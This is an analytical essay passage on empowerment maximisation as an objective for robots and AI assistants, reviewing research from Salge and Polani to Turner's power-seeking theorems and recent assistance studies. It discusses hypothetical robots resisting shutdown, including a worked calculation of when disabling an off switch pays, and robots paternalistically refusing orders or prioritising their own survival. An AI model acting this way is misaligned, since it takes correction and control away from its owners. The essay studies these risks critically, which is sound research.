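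In the naive sense, the empowerment robot has a fair chance of counting as ethical in cases like the hole, where the danger is close, physical and severe. This is a conjecture about how observers would judge the robot, and nobody has asked them yet.

A robot that maximises empowerment is an implicit ethical agent if its designers chose that objective for its protective effects and those effects occur. Salge and Polani chose empowerment for that reason. The robot differs from the plastic knife in that its designers don't have to think of holes in advance for it to keep people out of them. This flexibility also makes it harder for designers to foresee what else the robot will do.

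Whether the robot is an explicit agent depends on how strict the definition is. It simulates consequences and ranks them by what they leave a person able to do, which nearly meets Winfield's standard, although none of its rules has been labelled ethical. It does not meet Dennis and Fisher's standard, because its calculation involves no question of right or wrong. Their standard seems better here, because the program that kept a bicycle upright by maximising empowerment performed the same kind of computation, and nobody would call that moral reasoning. Computing a person's empowerment instead of the machine's own makes the result more welcome to that person, but the kind of reasoning stays the same. Adapting Reilly-Cooper's remark, one can say at most that the robot attends to one moral consideration, and only if people's options matter morally.

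A robot that maximises empowerment is not a full ethical agent. If asked why it stopped the person at the hole, it could report that one action scored 2 bits and the other 0, which would explain the choice but not justify it. In Kant's terms, it acts at best in accordance with duty, not from duty, and it would push the person in if somebody reversed the sign of empowerment in its objective. If it goes wrong, responsibility lies with the people who chose the sign, the weights and the horizon, and who decided whose empowerment it should count.

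## Whose options the robot protects, and how it then behaves

An empowerment-driven robot's behaviour depends heavily on whose actions and whose perceptions go into the calculation. The three quantities that Salge and Polani match to Asimov's laws differ in this respect.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Corresponding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | the robot's | the robot's | Third (self-preservation) |
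| Human empowerment | the person's | the person's | First (protection from harm) |
| Transfer empowerment | the person's | the robot's | Second (obedience) |

The robot makes the choice in all three cases, even when only the person's options count.

Salge and Polani simulated a person and a robot on a flat floor with obstacles. They show most of the results as maps, where the shade of each spot gives the empowerment that would result if the robot stood there. A robot that follows such a map moves towards the lighter areas.

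### The robot's own options

Salge and Polani describe a real robot that Leu and colleagues built in 2013 to follow a person around a room. The engineers hard-coded this behaviour, but the robot also tried to keep its own empowerment high. It therefore stayed clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person, where it would have had little room to move. The robot's model did not include the person's behaviour.

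Salge and Polani's own simulation included a person. The robot had a common safety feature that shut it down whenever it came within a set distance of somebody. Within that distance the robot could do nothing, so its empowerment was zero. Its empowerment was also low some way beyond that distance, because the person might walk towards it. When the robot had a more accurate model of where the person was heading, the area of low empowerment became smaller and more sharply defined, and the robot could stay close to the person and keep more of its empowerment by staying behind them.

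On the grid from the earlier examples, a robot on open floor has 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step. If somebody nearby shuts it down one time in ten before it can move, it has 0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits. Moving out of reach would restore the other 0.23 bits, so a shutdown feature that engineers added to protect people gives the robot a reason to avoid them. The loss is the same whether the person is hostile or just clumsy.

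Robot empowerment can also attract the robot to people who will recharge or repair it within its horizon. Salge and Polani expect it to drift away over time from people who offer no such benefit. It would presumably keep furthest from those whose movements are hardest to predict, such as small children or somebody who is ill and stumbling, though they may need its help most.

### The person's options

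In the simulation of human empowerment, a laser beam bars the person's way. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. When the person stands near the beam, the map is lightest where the robot would block the beam and let the person through. It is dark right around the person, because the robot would be in the way there. Far from the person, the map is flat, because the robot's exact position makes no difference to what the person can do.

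On the grid, a person on open floor can reach 61 cells in five steps. A beam one step to their right leaves them 36, so blocking it raises their empowerment by 0.76 bits. If the beam is five steps away, it cuts off only one cell, and blocking it adds 0.02 bits. At six steps, blocking it adds nothing. The robot therefore has no reason to go to the beam until the person is near enough to cross it.

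Salge and Polani think this would lead the robot to protect people and support what they are trying to do. But the robot has no information about whether the person wants to cross or why the beam is there. If someone had installed it to keep visitors out of a laboratory, the robot would open the way for any visitor whose empowerment it was maximising, unless its model included a danger on the other side.

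### The person's influence on the robot

A robot that maximises only human empowerment has no reason to stay around when its position makes no difference to the person. Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment to keep the robot available. This preserves what they call "operational proximity", meaning that the person can affect the robot, however far away it is.

The first simulation of transfer empowerment uses the safety shutdown again. A person can stop the robot by stepping towards it, which gives them some influence on where it ends up. The map shows a faint light ring around the person at the shutdown distance. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then high almost everywhere in the person's line of sight, except inside the shutdown circle. In the grid world, a person has 2.32 bits of influence on what the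 robot perceives if it copies all five of their moves, and none if it ignores them.

Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn a robot's regular responses and use their own movements as simple gestures to direct it, though they acknowledge that this is far from following spoken orders. Transfer empowerment rewards consistency, but a consistent robot may still be disobedient. A robot that goes left whenever the person signals right, and right whenever they signal left, gives them as much influence as one that goes the way they signal, just as reversed wiring gave full empowerment in the two-button example. People could get used to such a robot, but it would not satisfy Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey human orders.

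### A companion in a dungeon

Salge had already tried a combination of three such quantities in a computer game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), designed a computer-controlled companion for a player who explores a dungeon. The player, the companion and their enemies take turns to move one step, shoot or wait. At each turn the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

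0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

Transfer empowerment here goes in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions. The researchers found the weights by experiment and had the companion look two turns ahead. They evaluated the companion by describing what it did in scenarios they set up, and left testing whether people would enjoy playing with it for later.

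The companion protected the player and followed them through a corridor it would have avoided for its own sake. It also preferred the squares diagonal to the player, where it was close but not in the way. However, the researchers had to correct two faults.

The first fault was that the companion ignored injuries. In many games, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so its empowerment doesn't fall until it dies. The companion defended the player only if it could foresee the player's death within two turns. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made wounded characters' actions fail more often, in proportion to the health each character had lost. Wounds then lowered empowerment, so the companion tried to prevent them.

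The companion also fled from the player, because the player had a weapon and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers solved this with a "trust" assumption. Before calculating its expected empowerment, the companion discarded any player action that would probably reduce its empowerment to zero. This made it more willing to stay within the player's range.

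The companion did not learn this trust from the player's conduct, and it would equally trust a player who meant to shoot it. Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that some coordination of this kind is strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, and suggest that a companion could learn how its player is likely to act.

In the hardest scenario, one enemy threatens the player and another threatens the companion. If the player is healthy enough to survive a shot, the companion first gets itself out of danger and lets the player take the hit. It then kills the player's attacker before it can kill the player, and deals with its own pursuer last. Asimov's laws put a robot's own survival last, so under those laws the companion should have helped the player at once.

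Salge and Polani admit that the companion violates the strict order of the laws, but they think its choice may well be in the player's interest. Losing one health point could be worth it if the player still has a companion afterwards. This depends on the companion correctly predicting how much damage the shot will do. When Guckelsberger and colleagues ran the scenario again with the player on one health point, so that the shot would be fatal, the companion sacrificed itself.

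This defends the result well, but it doesn't describe how the companion arrived at it. The companion looked only two turns ahead, so it could not have worked out how useful it would be to the player later in the game. It saved itself because its own survival added to the sum, and a wound to the player reduced the sum comparatively little.

### How many bits of the robot's are worth one of the person's

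With the weights in the game, one bit of the player's empowerment counts as much as 2.5 bits of the companion's. Suppose a household robot used the same weights on the open grid with a five-step horizon, where it and its owner can each reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. Ignoring transfer empowerment, the robot would let its owner's reach shrink to 12 cells to avoid being destroyed. If saving itself would leave the owner with only 11, it would sacrifice itself. It is hard to think of a reason for drawing the line between 11 and 12 cells.

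The weights also depend on how engineers model the robot. If they give it finer sensors, its empowerment in bits goes up and its survival counts for more relative to its owner's options, even though it is no more useful to its owner.

A strict ranking would need no weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested one that puts the player's empowerment first, transfer empowerment second and the companion's own last. A year later, Salge and Polani argued that this would fail because some action will nearly always be slightly better for the person than the others, and the lower-ranked quantities would then have no influence. On the grid, the robot would let itself be destroyed to save its owner from losing one reachable cell out of 61. Salge and Polani considered a weighted sum instead, but doubted that the weights could be set in a non-arbitrary way.

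### Whether a longer horizon would settle it

Salge and Polani begin their suggested solution with a thought experiment in which a robot must choose between scratching one human and allowing the destruction of all the robots on earth, which are perfectly peaceful. Under a strict reading of the Three Laws, the robot must allow their destruction, but most people would probably accept the scratch.

The reason, according to Salge and Polani, is that losing the robots would cause people much bigger problems later. People would have no robots to carry out their wishes, fewer to protect them, and a lot of work to do rebuilding the robots. If the robot looked far enough ahead, these problems would lower the human empowerment it calculated. Salge and Polani therefore conjecture that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would also preserve itself and respond to people,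 without separate terms for either. The empowerment calculation would then determine the trade-off.

The part about self-preservation is plausible if the robot is useful and hard to replace, because it then serves its owner by surviving. If a better robot is arriving tomorrow, the old one should let its owner scrap it. A robot that preserves itself only when it is needed is an improvement on robot empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to resist replacement even when nobody needs it any more.

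It is more doubtful that the robot would be responsive to people. A robot that reacts reliably extends what a person can bring about, provided they can perceive the results. Salge and Polani point out that human and transfer empowerment become identical if the person and the robot can both sense everything. But people often give orders that reduce their own options. If the robot's owner tells it to give their car to a nephew, the Second Law requires obedience, while the conjectured robot may calculate that the owner will have more options with the car. The further ahead the robot looks, the more such orders it will have reason to refuse, and the more paternalistic it will become.

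The thought experiment is too easy because a scratch hardly affects what a person can do and so barely reduces their empowerment over any time horizon. If the robot had to kill the person instead, it could still calculate that the rescued robots would prevent many deaths later. Salge and Polani's argument gives the robot no reason to refuse, because the argument counts future injuries to humans in general. It also needs a rule for adding up the empowerment of many people, since the formula measures the empowerment of one person.

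Long horizons also raise practical difficulties. They take a lot of computation, a drawback that *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) acknowledges too. Fixing action sequences in advance may be tolerable for three steps but makes little sense for ten years. Nobody can predict the effects that most of a robot's actions today will have over ten years, so many of its choices would score nearly the same, and it would need some other principle to decide between them.

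Salge and Polani offered the idea as a hypothesis and did not simulate it. Until somebody shows that it works, designers have to choose the weights themselves, including the weight on the robot's own empowerment.

### When the robot's gain is a person's loss

The maps of robot empowerment and transfer empowerment around the person show a conflict. The robot begins to lose control of its own position in the same ring where the person gains influence over it. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something two agents share is a limited resource, and that if one has full control, the other has none. They therefore generally prefer to measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, because the reverse could give the robot an incentive to take control away from the person.

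Their conclusion needs the qualification that two agents can both have control of the same thing only as long as neither expects the other to use it. For example, a staircase lamp might have switches at the top and bottom, either of which turns it on or off. If each of two people knows that the other will leave the lamp alone, both have 1 bit of empowerment over it. If the person upstairs starts flipping their switch at random, the empowerment of the person downstairs drops to 0.

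A robot that maximises its own empowerment can therefore deal with an unpredictable person in two ways. It can keep away, as in the simulation, or make the person more predictable, for instance by locking a door. Robot empowerment gives the robot no reason to avoid the second. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reports a related experiment in which an agent with this motivation, alone in a simulated world, rearranged the blocks there to suit its own body. A household robot that did the same would be rearranging somebody's home.

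A robot that maximises only its own empowerment does not aim to make people worse off, and will do so only where that increases its empowerment. By contrast, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes game adversaries designed to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

Guckelsberger and Salge point out in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016) that deactivating a robot reduces its empowerment to zero, even if its battery is full. They conclude that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop anybody from shutting it down.

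Adding human empowerment to the objective helps, but may not be enough. Suppose a person can move in the usual five ways or switch the robot off, which gives them six outcomes, or 2.58 bits. If the robot disables the switch, they have 2.32 bits. With the weights from the game, again leaving out transfer empowerment, this lowers the robot's score by 0.13 points. A shutdown would lower it by 0.46 points, so disabling the switch gives a higher expected score if the robot estimates the chance of a shutdown at more than about 28 per cent. Transfer empowerment from the person to the robot would count in favour of leaving the switch alone, because the switch is one of the person's ways of affecting the robot.

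The trust assumption would probably also protect the switch. A robot that ignores the possibility that its owner will shut it down has no reason to prevent a shutdown. But this works only because the robot is wrong about its owner. If engineers later gave it a more accurate model of people, it would again have a reason to prevent a shutdown.

### Why many other goals lead to the same behaviour

Setting the weight on robot empowerment to zero would not necessarily solve the problem, because a robot can achieve most goals more easily if it is still running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of this idea using Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function assigns a value to each state. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible.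 They kept the environment fixed and studied which behaviour would be optimal under different reward functions.

Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and it maximises only its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the optimal robot avoids shutdown in the other four, even though none of the rewards is given for surviving. If there were 99 other places where it could stay, shutdown would be best in only one case out of a hundred.

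The general theorem relies on symmetries of this kind. It applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same arrangement, and both sets are suitably separate from the other outcomes. If the rewards of any reward function are then reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this result for a toy environment in the original paper, showing that avoiding the state that represents shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reassignments.

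Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a given state across many possible goals, excluding the reward for the state itself. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent permanently stuck in one place has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two places to stay has 2/3. Empowerment is a similar measure, but they consider power better for their purpose because empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, its value changes with whether the number of steps is odd or even. They also show that seeking power is not always optimal. In another example, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

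The theorem matters for Salge and Polani's proposal because somebody else gives their robot its mission. If that mission is like most of the reward functions in the theorem, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown even before anyone adds an empowerment term, so human empowerment has to outweigh the mission as well.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite environment. Trained agents are rarely optimal, real robots see only part of their surroundings, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to a range of non-optimal decision-makers, as long as changing a parameter can direct them towards different outcomes.

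An agent may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), argue that an agent whose goal is compatible with its behaviour in training is still likely, under certain assumptions, to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that theorems of this kind make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. It argues that they are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, as few household robots will.

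*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the step from the theorems to the claim that advanced AI would disempower humanity. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown and preserving options, and an agent can do both without taking control of everybody else. This criticism seems right, because Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

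But a household robot can behave badly without disempowering humanity. If it disables its off switch, it takes an option away from its owner. A robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to do this regardless of the theorem, because its goal is to keep its options open.

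## Helping people without knowing what they want

Turner and colleagues' theorem suggests that keeping options open is a good strategy for most goals, which is worrying in a robot that acts for itself. But a robot could use the same strategy for someone else. As Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques argued in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still help by widening the range of situations that person can reach, because this is useful for most goals the person might have.

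The argument for goal-agnostic help goes like this:

1. It is hard for a machine to infer what a person wants.
2. A machine that acts on a wrong inference can do harm.
3. The more outcomes a person can reach, the more of their possible goals they can achieve.
4. So a machine that does not know somebody's goal should raise their empowerment and leave the goal to them.

The usual alternative is an assistant that works out the person's goal and pursues it. In the standard formal version, the assistance game, a human and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot estimates the goal from the human's actions and acts on that estimate.

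*AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways that inferring a person's goal can fail. People may not act as rationally as the robot's model assumes, or their real goal may not be among the candidates the robot is considering. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A and D shut because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

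The group, which included Daniel Polani, also had a reason that applies even when the robot guesses correctly what a person wants. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person. Either way they get to the other end, but a person who walks there still controls where they go.

The premise that goals are hard to infer is weakest when people can say what they want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, object that an assistant which keeps asking questions interrupts people and becomes a burden. That is a good reason not to ask a programmer about every line of code, but it hardly applies to asking somebody once which room they are trying to get to.

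### The first experiments, 2020 to 2021

Du and colleagues first simulated a person in a grid of cells. The person headed straight for a goal but could not move the heavy blocks that trapped them. An assistant could move the blocks one cell at a time, and could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. Some assistants inferred the goal from the person's moves, and others tried to maximise the number of distinct states that could follow. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals.

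| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner: success (steps) | Person trapped in the centre: success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

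The step counts are averages over the successful trials. Inference worked best when the list of candidates was short and correct. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further information, and they stayed stuck until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. The empowerment assistant avoided these deadlocks, but people trapped in the centre took two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal.

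These people could not speak, and one word from them would have ended the deadlock. Du and colleagues concluded that inferring what a person wants works better than maximising their empowerment when the inference is accurate, and suggested combining the two methods.

They then tested real people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands but was not given the site's location. True empowerment took too long to compute during a game, so the researchers used a rough substitute. The program simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

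Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that received a bonus for empowerment. The second copilot had learnt to keep the craft slow and steady. This made the craft easier to steer, but the copilot also took away some of the player's control over the side thrusters.

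This is good evidence that empowerment can improve an assistant, but it does not test whether empowerment alone can help someone whose goal is unknown. Both copilots were rewarded during training for landing at the right site, and the empowerment bonus was a small addition. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere and landing ends the game.

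Franzmeyer and colleagues removed the task reward from their grid experiments. They rewarded the helper only for the number, or variety, of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of steps. In one experiment, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learnt to stand on the switch if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In the other experiment, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, so the leader needed no help. A helper that looked far ahead kept out of the way, but one that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have fewer options inside.

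The older AvE method opened the door only with a horizon of three steps, and it blocked the dead end with horizons of three and twelve steps. It did not handle both situations correctly at any of the three horizons reported.

For two larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, which was how unpredictable the leader's next move was. In the first game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it up, and the helper was about as useful to the leader as one trained on a reward for apples. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect they did better because the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the simpler measure gave the helpers something to learn from at every step.

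So goal-agnostic help can work without any reward for the task, at least for simulated leaders. But it can cause the same kind of harm as wrong inferences. An assistant that maximises empowerment may block a person's way to their goal because the goal is in a place with few exits, just as an assistant that infers goals may block it because it thinks the person wants something else.

### From more options to more reward

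The experiments did not show when having more options helps people get more of what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proved what they believe is the first formal link between the two.

They used a variant called effective empowerment, which replaces the ideal mix of actions in the original definition with people's actual behaviour and adds up the influence their actions have over time:

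𝓔 = average of the sum over t of γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The researchers used γ = 0.9 in their experiments, so the assistant looked about ten steps ahead on average.

Their theorem compares 𝓔 with J, the average reward that people obtain across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a long enough horizon,

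√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, and β measures how reliably people choose the actions that are best for their goals. At β = 0 they choose at random. Rearranged, the inequality gives a minimum for the average reward, J ≥ (e/β)√𝓔. With β = 5, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.54. (The unit here is the natural one, equal to 1.44 bits.) Because of the square root, doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times as much empowerment.

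The theorem guarantees only a minimum. An assistant that knew what people wanted and brought it to them might give them a much higher reward while scoring lower on empowerment.

The proof also depends on how goals are distributed. Myers and colleagues assume that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the possible states is equally likely, so a person is as likely to want to be in a store room as in the kitchen. Suppose a robot can open either the kitchen door or the doors to three store rooms, and the person can also stay where they are. Opening the store rooms gives the person four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, while opening the kitchen gives them two, or 1 bit. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore opens the store rooms. If the person is equally likely to want each of the four rooms, this lets them go where they want 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent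 if the robot opens the kitchen. But if they want the kitchen 90 per cent of the time, opening the store rooms helps only 10 per cent of the time. In this example, maximising empowerment works better than always opening the kitchen only if the person wants the kitchen less than half the time.

Myers and colleagues write that the argument also works for other distributions of goals if the objective is corrected to favour states that people are more likely to want. To make that correction, an engineer must learn something about what people want, at least in general. This is much easier than finding out what one particular person wants, but the assistant is then no longer completely goal-agnostic.

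The theorem also assumes that people can reach any state given unlimited time. That seems to rule out death, or a hole that nobody can climb out of. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the rescues that Salge and Polani had in mind, although protecting options looks most sensible in those cases.

Myers and colleagues' assistant estimates effective empowerment by learning to predict the future in two ways, with and without taking account of the person's current action. If the two predictions differ a lot, the action matters, and the assistant receives a higher reward. In a grid with two blocks, this method did about as well as AvE, though it learnt more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested it in *Overcooked*, a game about cooking together in a small kitchen, where a program trained to imitate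 people played the human cook.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The figures are average scores in the game. In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, instead of finishing the soup in a different pot that was nearly full.

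This was a clear advance on the 2020 method. It is weaker evidence against inference, because the inferring assistant in the comparison barely beat random moves in the first kitchen and did much worse than random in the third. The comparison also involved no real people.

### A person with one firm aim

Someone who wants to work in a small study at the end of a corridor is in the same position as the leader with its apple in a dead end. Inside the study they can only stay or leave, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment over one step, compared with 2.32 bits in the middle of the living room. A robot that looks one step ahead would therefore favour their staying in the living room. A longer horizon solves this problem because the robot then accounts for the fact that they can walk out again.

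The objective does not solve the problem of choices that people cannot walk away from. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with far fewer choices for their holidays. The researchers do not want an assistant to obstruct this decision, but nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so. A household assistant could do a good deal of damage just by never booking the couple's appointment at the fertility clinic.

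Effective empowerment has another difficulty with firm aims, because it depends on what people actually do. If somebody makes tea at seven every morning without fail, their effective empowerment at that moment is zero. An assistant that treats the habit as fixed gains nothing by helping. The proof avoids this by averaging over people with different goals, whose actions are informative because they differ. The one-step measure that Franzmeyer and colleagues used in the larger games has the same weakness. The leader scores highest when its next move is hardest to predict, which could mean that it is free to choose or that it is undecided.

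Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise empowerment for lacking a clear connection to achieving goals. For example, a vending machine might have one button that delivers tea or coffee at random and another that delivers soup or juice at random. The buttons give the customer 1 bit of empowerment, because the choice of button rules out half the drinks. They would give the same amount if one always delivered tea and the other always delivered soup. But with the random buttons, a customer who wants tea cannot be sure of getting it.

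Heitzig and Potham would instead list the goals a person might have and estimate, for each one, the probability C that the person would achieve it if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. Their measure of individual power is

power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all the goals

The reliable machine offers two drinks for certain, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the customer has 1 bit of power. The random machine offers each of four drinks with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the customer has 0 bits. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also based its measure on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

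The new measure detects unreliable help better. It also allows for human limitations, since its probabilities come from a model of how people actually behave when they want something. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic objective like this is enough to make AI systems safe and useful. So far they have supported it with proofs and worked examples, and left large-scale tests to a companion paper.

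However, the person who wants the kitchen is no better off, because the measure depends only on how attainable the listed goals are and weights them all equally. Three store rooms therefore still count for more than one kitchen.

### Pedestrians and programmers

Researchers have also applied human empowerment to robots that move through crowds. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulated robot that received a reward for the empowerment of the people around it, and reports that this produced socially compliant behaviour. In *In Search of a Lost Metric*, Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025) used human empowerment to assess robots rather than train them. Engineers usually count collisions, time the robots' journeys or measure the distance they keep, but Baddam and colleagues wanted to know how much freedom of movement the robot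 leaves to pedestrians.

Baddam and colleagues model pedestrians who can only move and who perceive only which spaces around them are occupied. They report that, in simulations, different navigation programs left pedestrians with significantly different amounts of empowerment, and that the measure agreed with intuitions about social behaviour. It probably does agree when a robot cuts somebody off, but a robot that follows a stranger home, always two cells behind, leaves all five of the stranger's next steps open and would score perfectly over one step. They propose their measure as a complement to existing measures, which seems right, since a rule about personal space might catch the robot that follows people.

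Ellis and colleagues applied the idea furthest from robots, training language models to help people write code. Programmers often find that an assistant starts well and then makes decisions it should have left to them. The researchers wanted one that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had something to decide.

They began with 4,138 programming problems and an attempted solution to each, written by a language model that stood in for a human programmer. They cut each solution at a random point and used another language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose likelihood stayed above a threshold (80 per cent in the main simulations). The reasoning is that predictable code gives a programmer little influence over what follows, so if the assistant writes it, the programmer's next contribution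 is more likely to matter.

In tests on 554 new problems, again with a language model standing in for the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over assistants trained by ordinary imitation. Eighteen people then tried both the assistant and an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
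|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share that people accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Only 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance in such a small group. The acceptance rates imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one, on average. People may therefore have preferred the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less, and the study did not compare it with another assistant that was equally brief.

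It is also debatable whether this assistant works without inferring what people want. It does not try to find out what the program is for, and the model that estimated the likelihoods was not given the problem the programmer was solving. But to complete somebody's next line, it has to predict what they are about to write, which is close to guessing their immediate intention. It is goal-agnostic mostly in that it stops when its prediction becomes uncertain, a policy that would also make sense for an assistant that did infer goals.

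### Useful and ethical

In both studies with real people, the researchers asked participants whether the assistant was useful but not whether it had behaved decently. Ellis and colleagues' participants said which assistant they would most enjoy using and which made more relevant suggestions. Du and colleagues' players rated statements from 1 to 7 about how much control they had, how often the copilot overrode them, whether it gave too much or too little help, and whether it made the game easier.

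The statement closest to a moral question is "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement." Players gave it an average of 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. When players compared the two copilots directly, their most common answer was a strong preference for the empowerment copilot, though the average was only 4.9.

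The tasks, which included landing an imaginary spacecraft and solving a programming puzzle, also gave the assistants no opportunity to harm anyone. No bystanders took part, but *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that helping one person can reduce another's empowerment. If a user were writing a program to steal passwords, the training objective would still favour completing its predictable lines. Du and colleagues hoped that their work would encourage ethical discussion of how to balance help with autonomy, and left philosophers, psychologists and sociologists to examine what kinds of autonomy matter to different people.

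### Wanting things for their own sake

The boldest case for empowerment came from outside robotics, in Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell asked readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million years. He hoped to outlive his body and explore the universe. He suspected that people with quite different values would at least want the option of doing such things, since hardly anybody would refuse more wealth, health and power.

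Cannell also argued that empowerment explains most of what people value. He sees curiosity, the pursuit of status and even fun as ways of gaining empowerment, with sexual attraction as the main exception. If he is right, an AI that increased humanity's empowerment would need to know very little else about human values.

One critic, who disagreed with Cannell broadly enough to write a separate post, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, pointed out in the discussion of empowerment that people do empowering things for different reasons. They breathe because of an innate drive. They check the weather forecast because experience has taught them that it helps. They avoid prison, even if they have never been there, because they have worked out or heard from others what it would be like. Cannell's theory suggests that people have fun for one of the last two reasons, but the critic thought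 the drive to have fun was innate. People who play cards all evening are mostly not preparing for anything, even if evolution gave them a taste for play because it once helped their ancestors to learn.

An assistant can safely protect people's empowerment and ignore their fun if fun is only a means to empowerment. But if people want fun for its own sake, the assistant will sacrifice something they value whenever it reduces their options. Cannell agreed that an AI that maximised only people's empowerment would never spend $100 of their money on a nice meal, because keeping the money leaves more possibilities open. He explained that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, so designers would have to model short-term enjoyment separately, which he expected to be much easier. This is why his title includes the word "almost".

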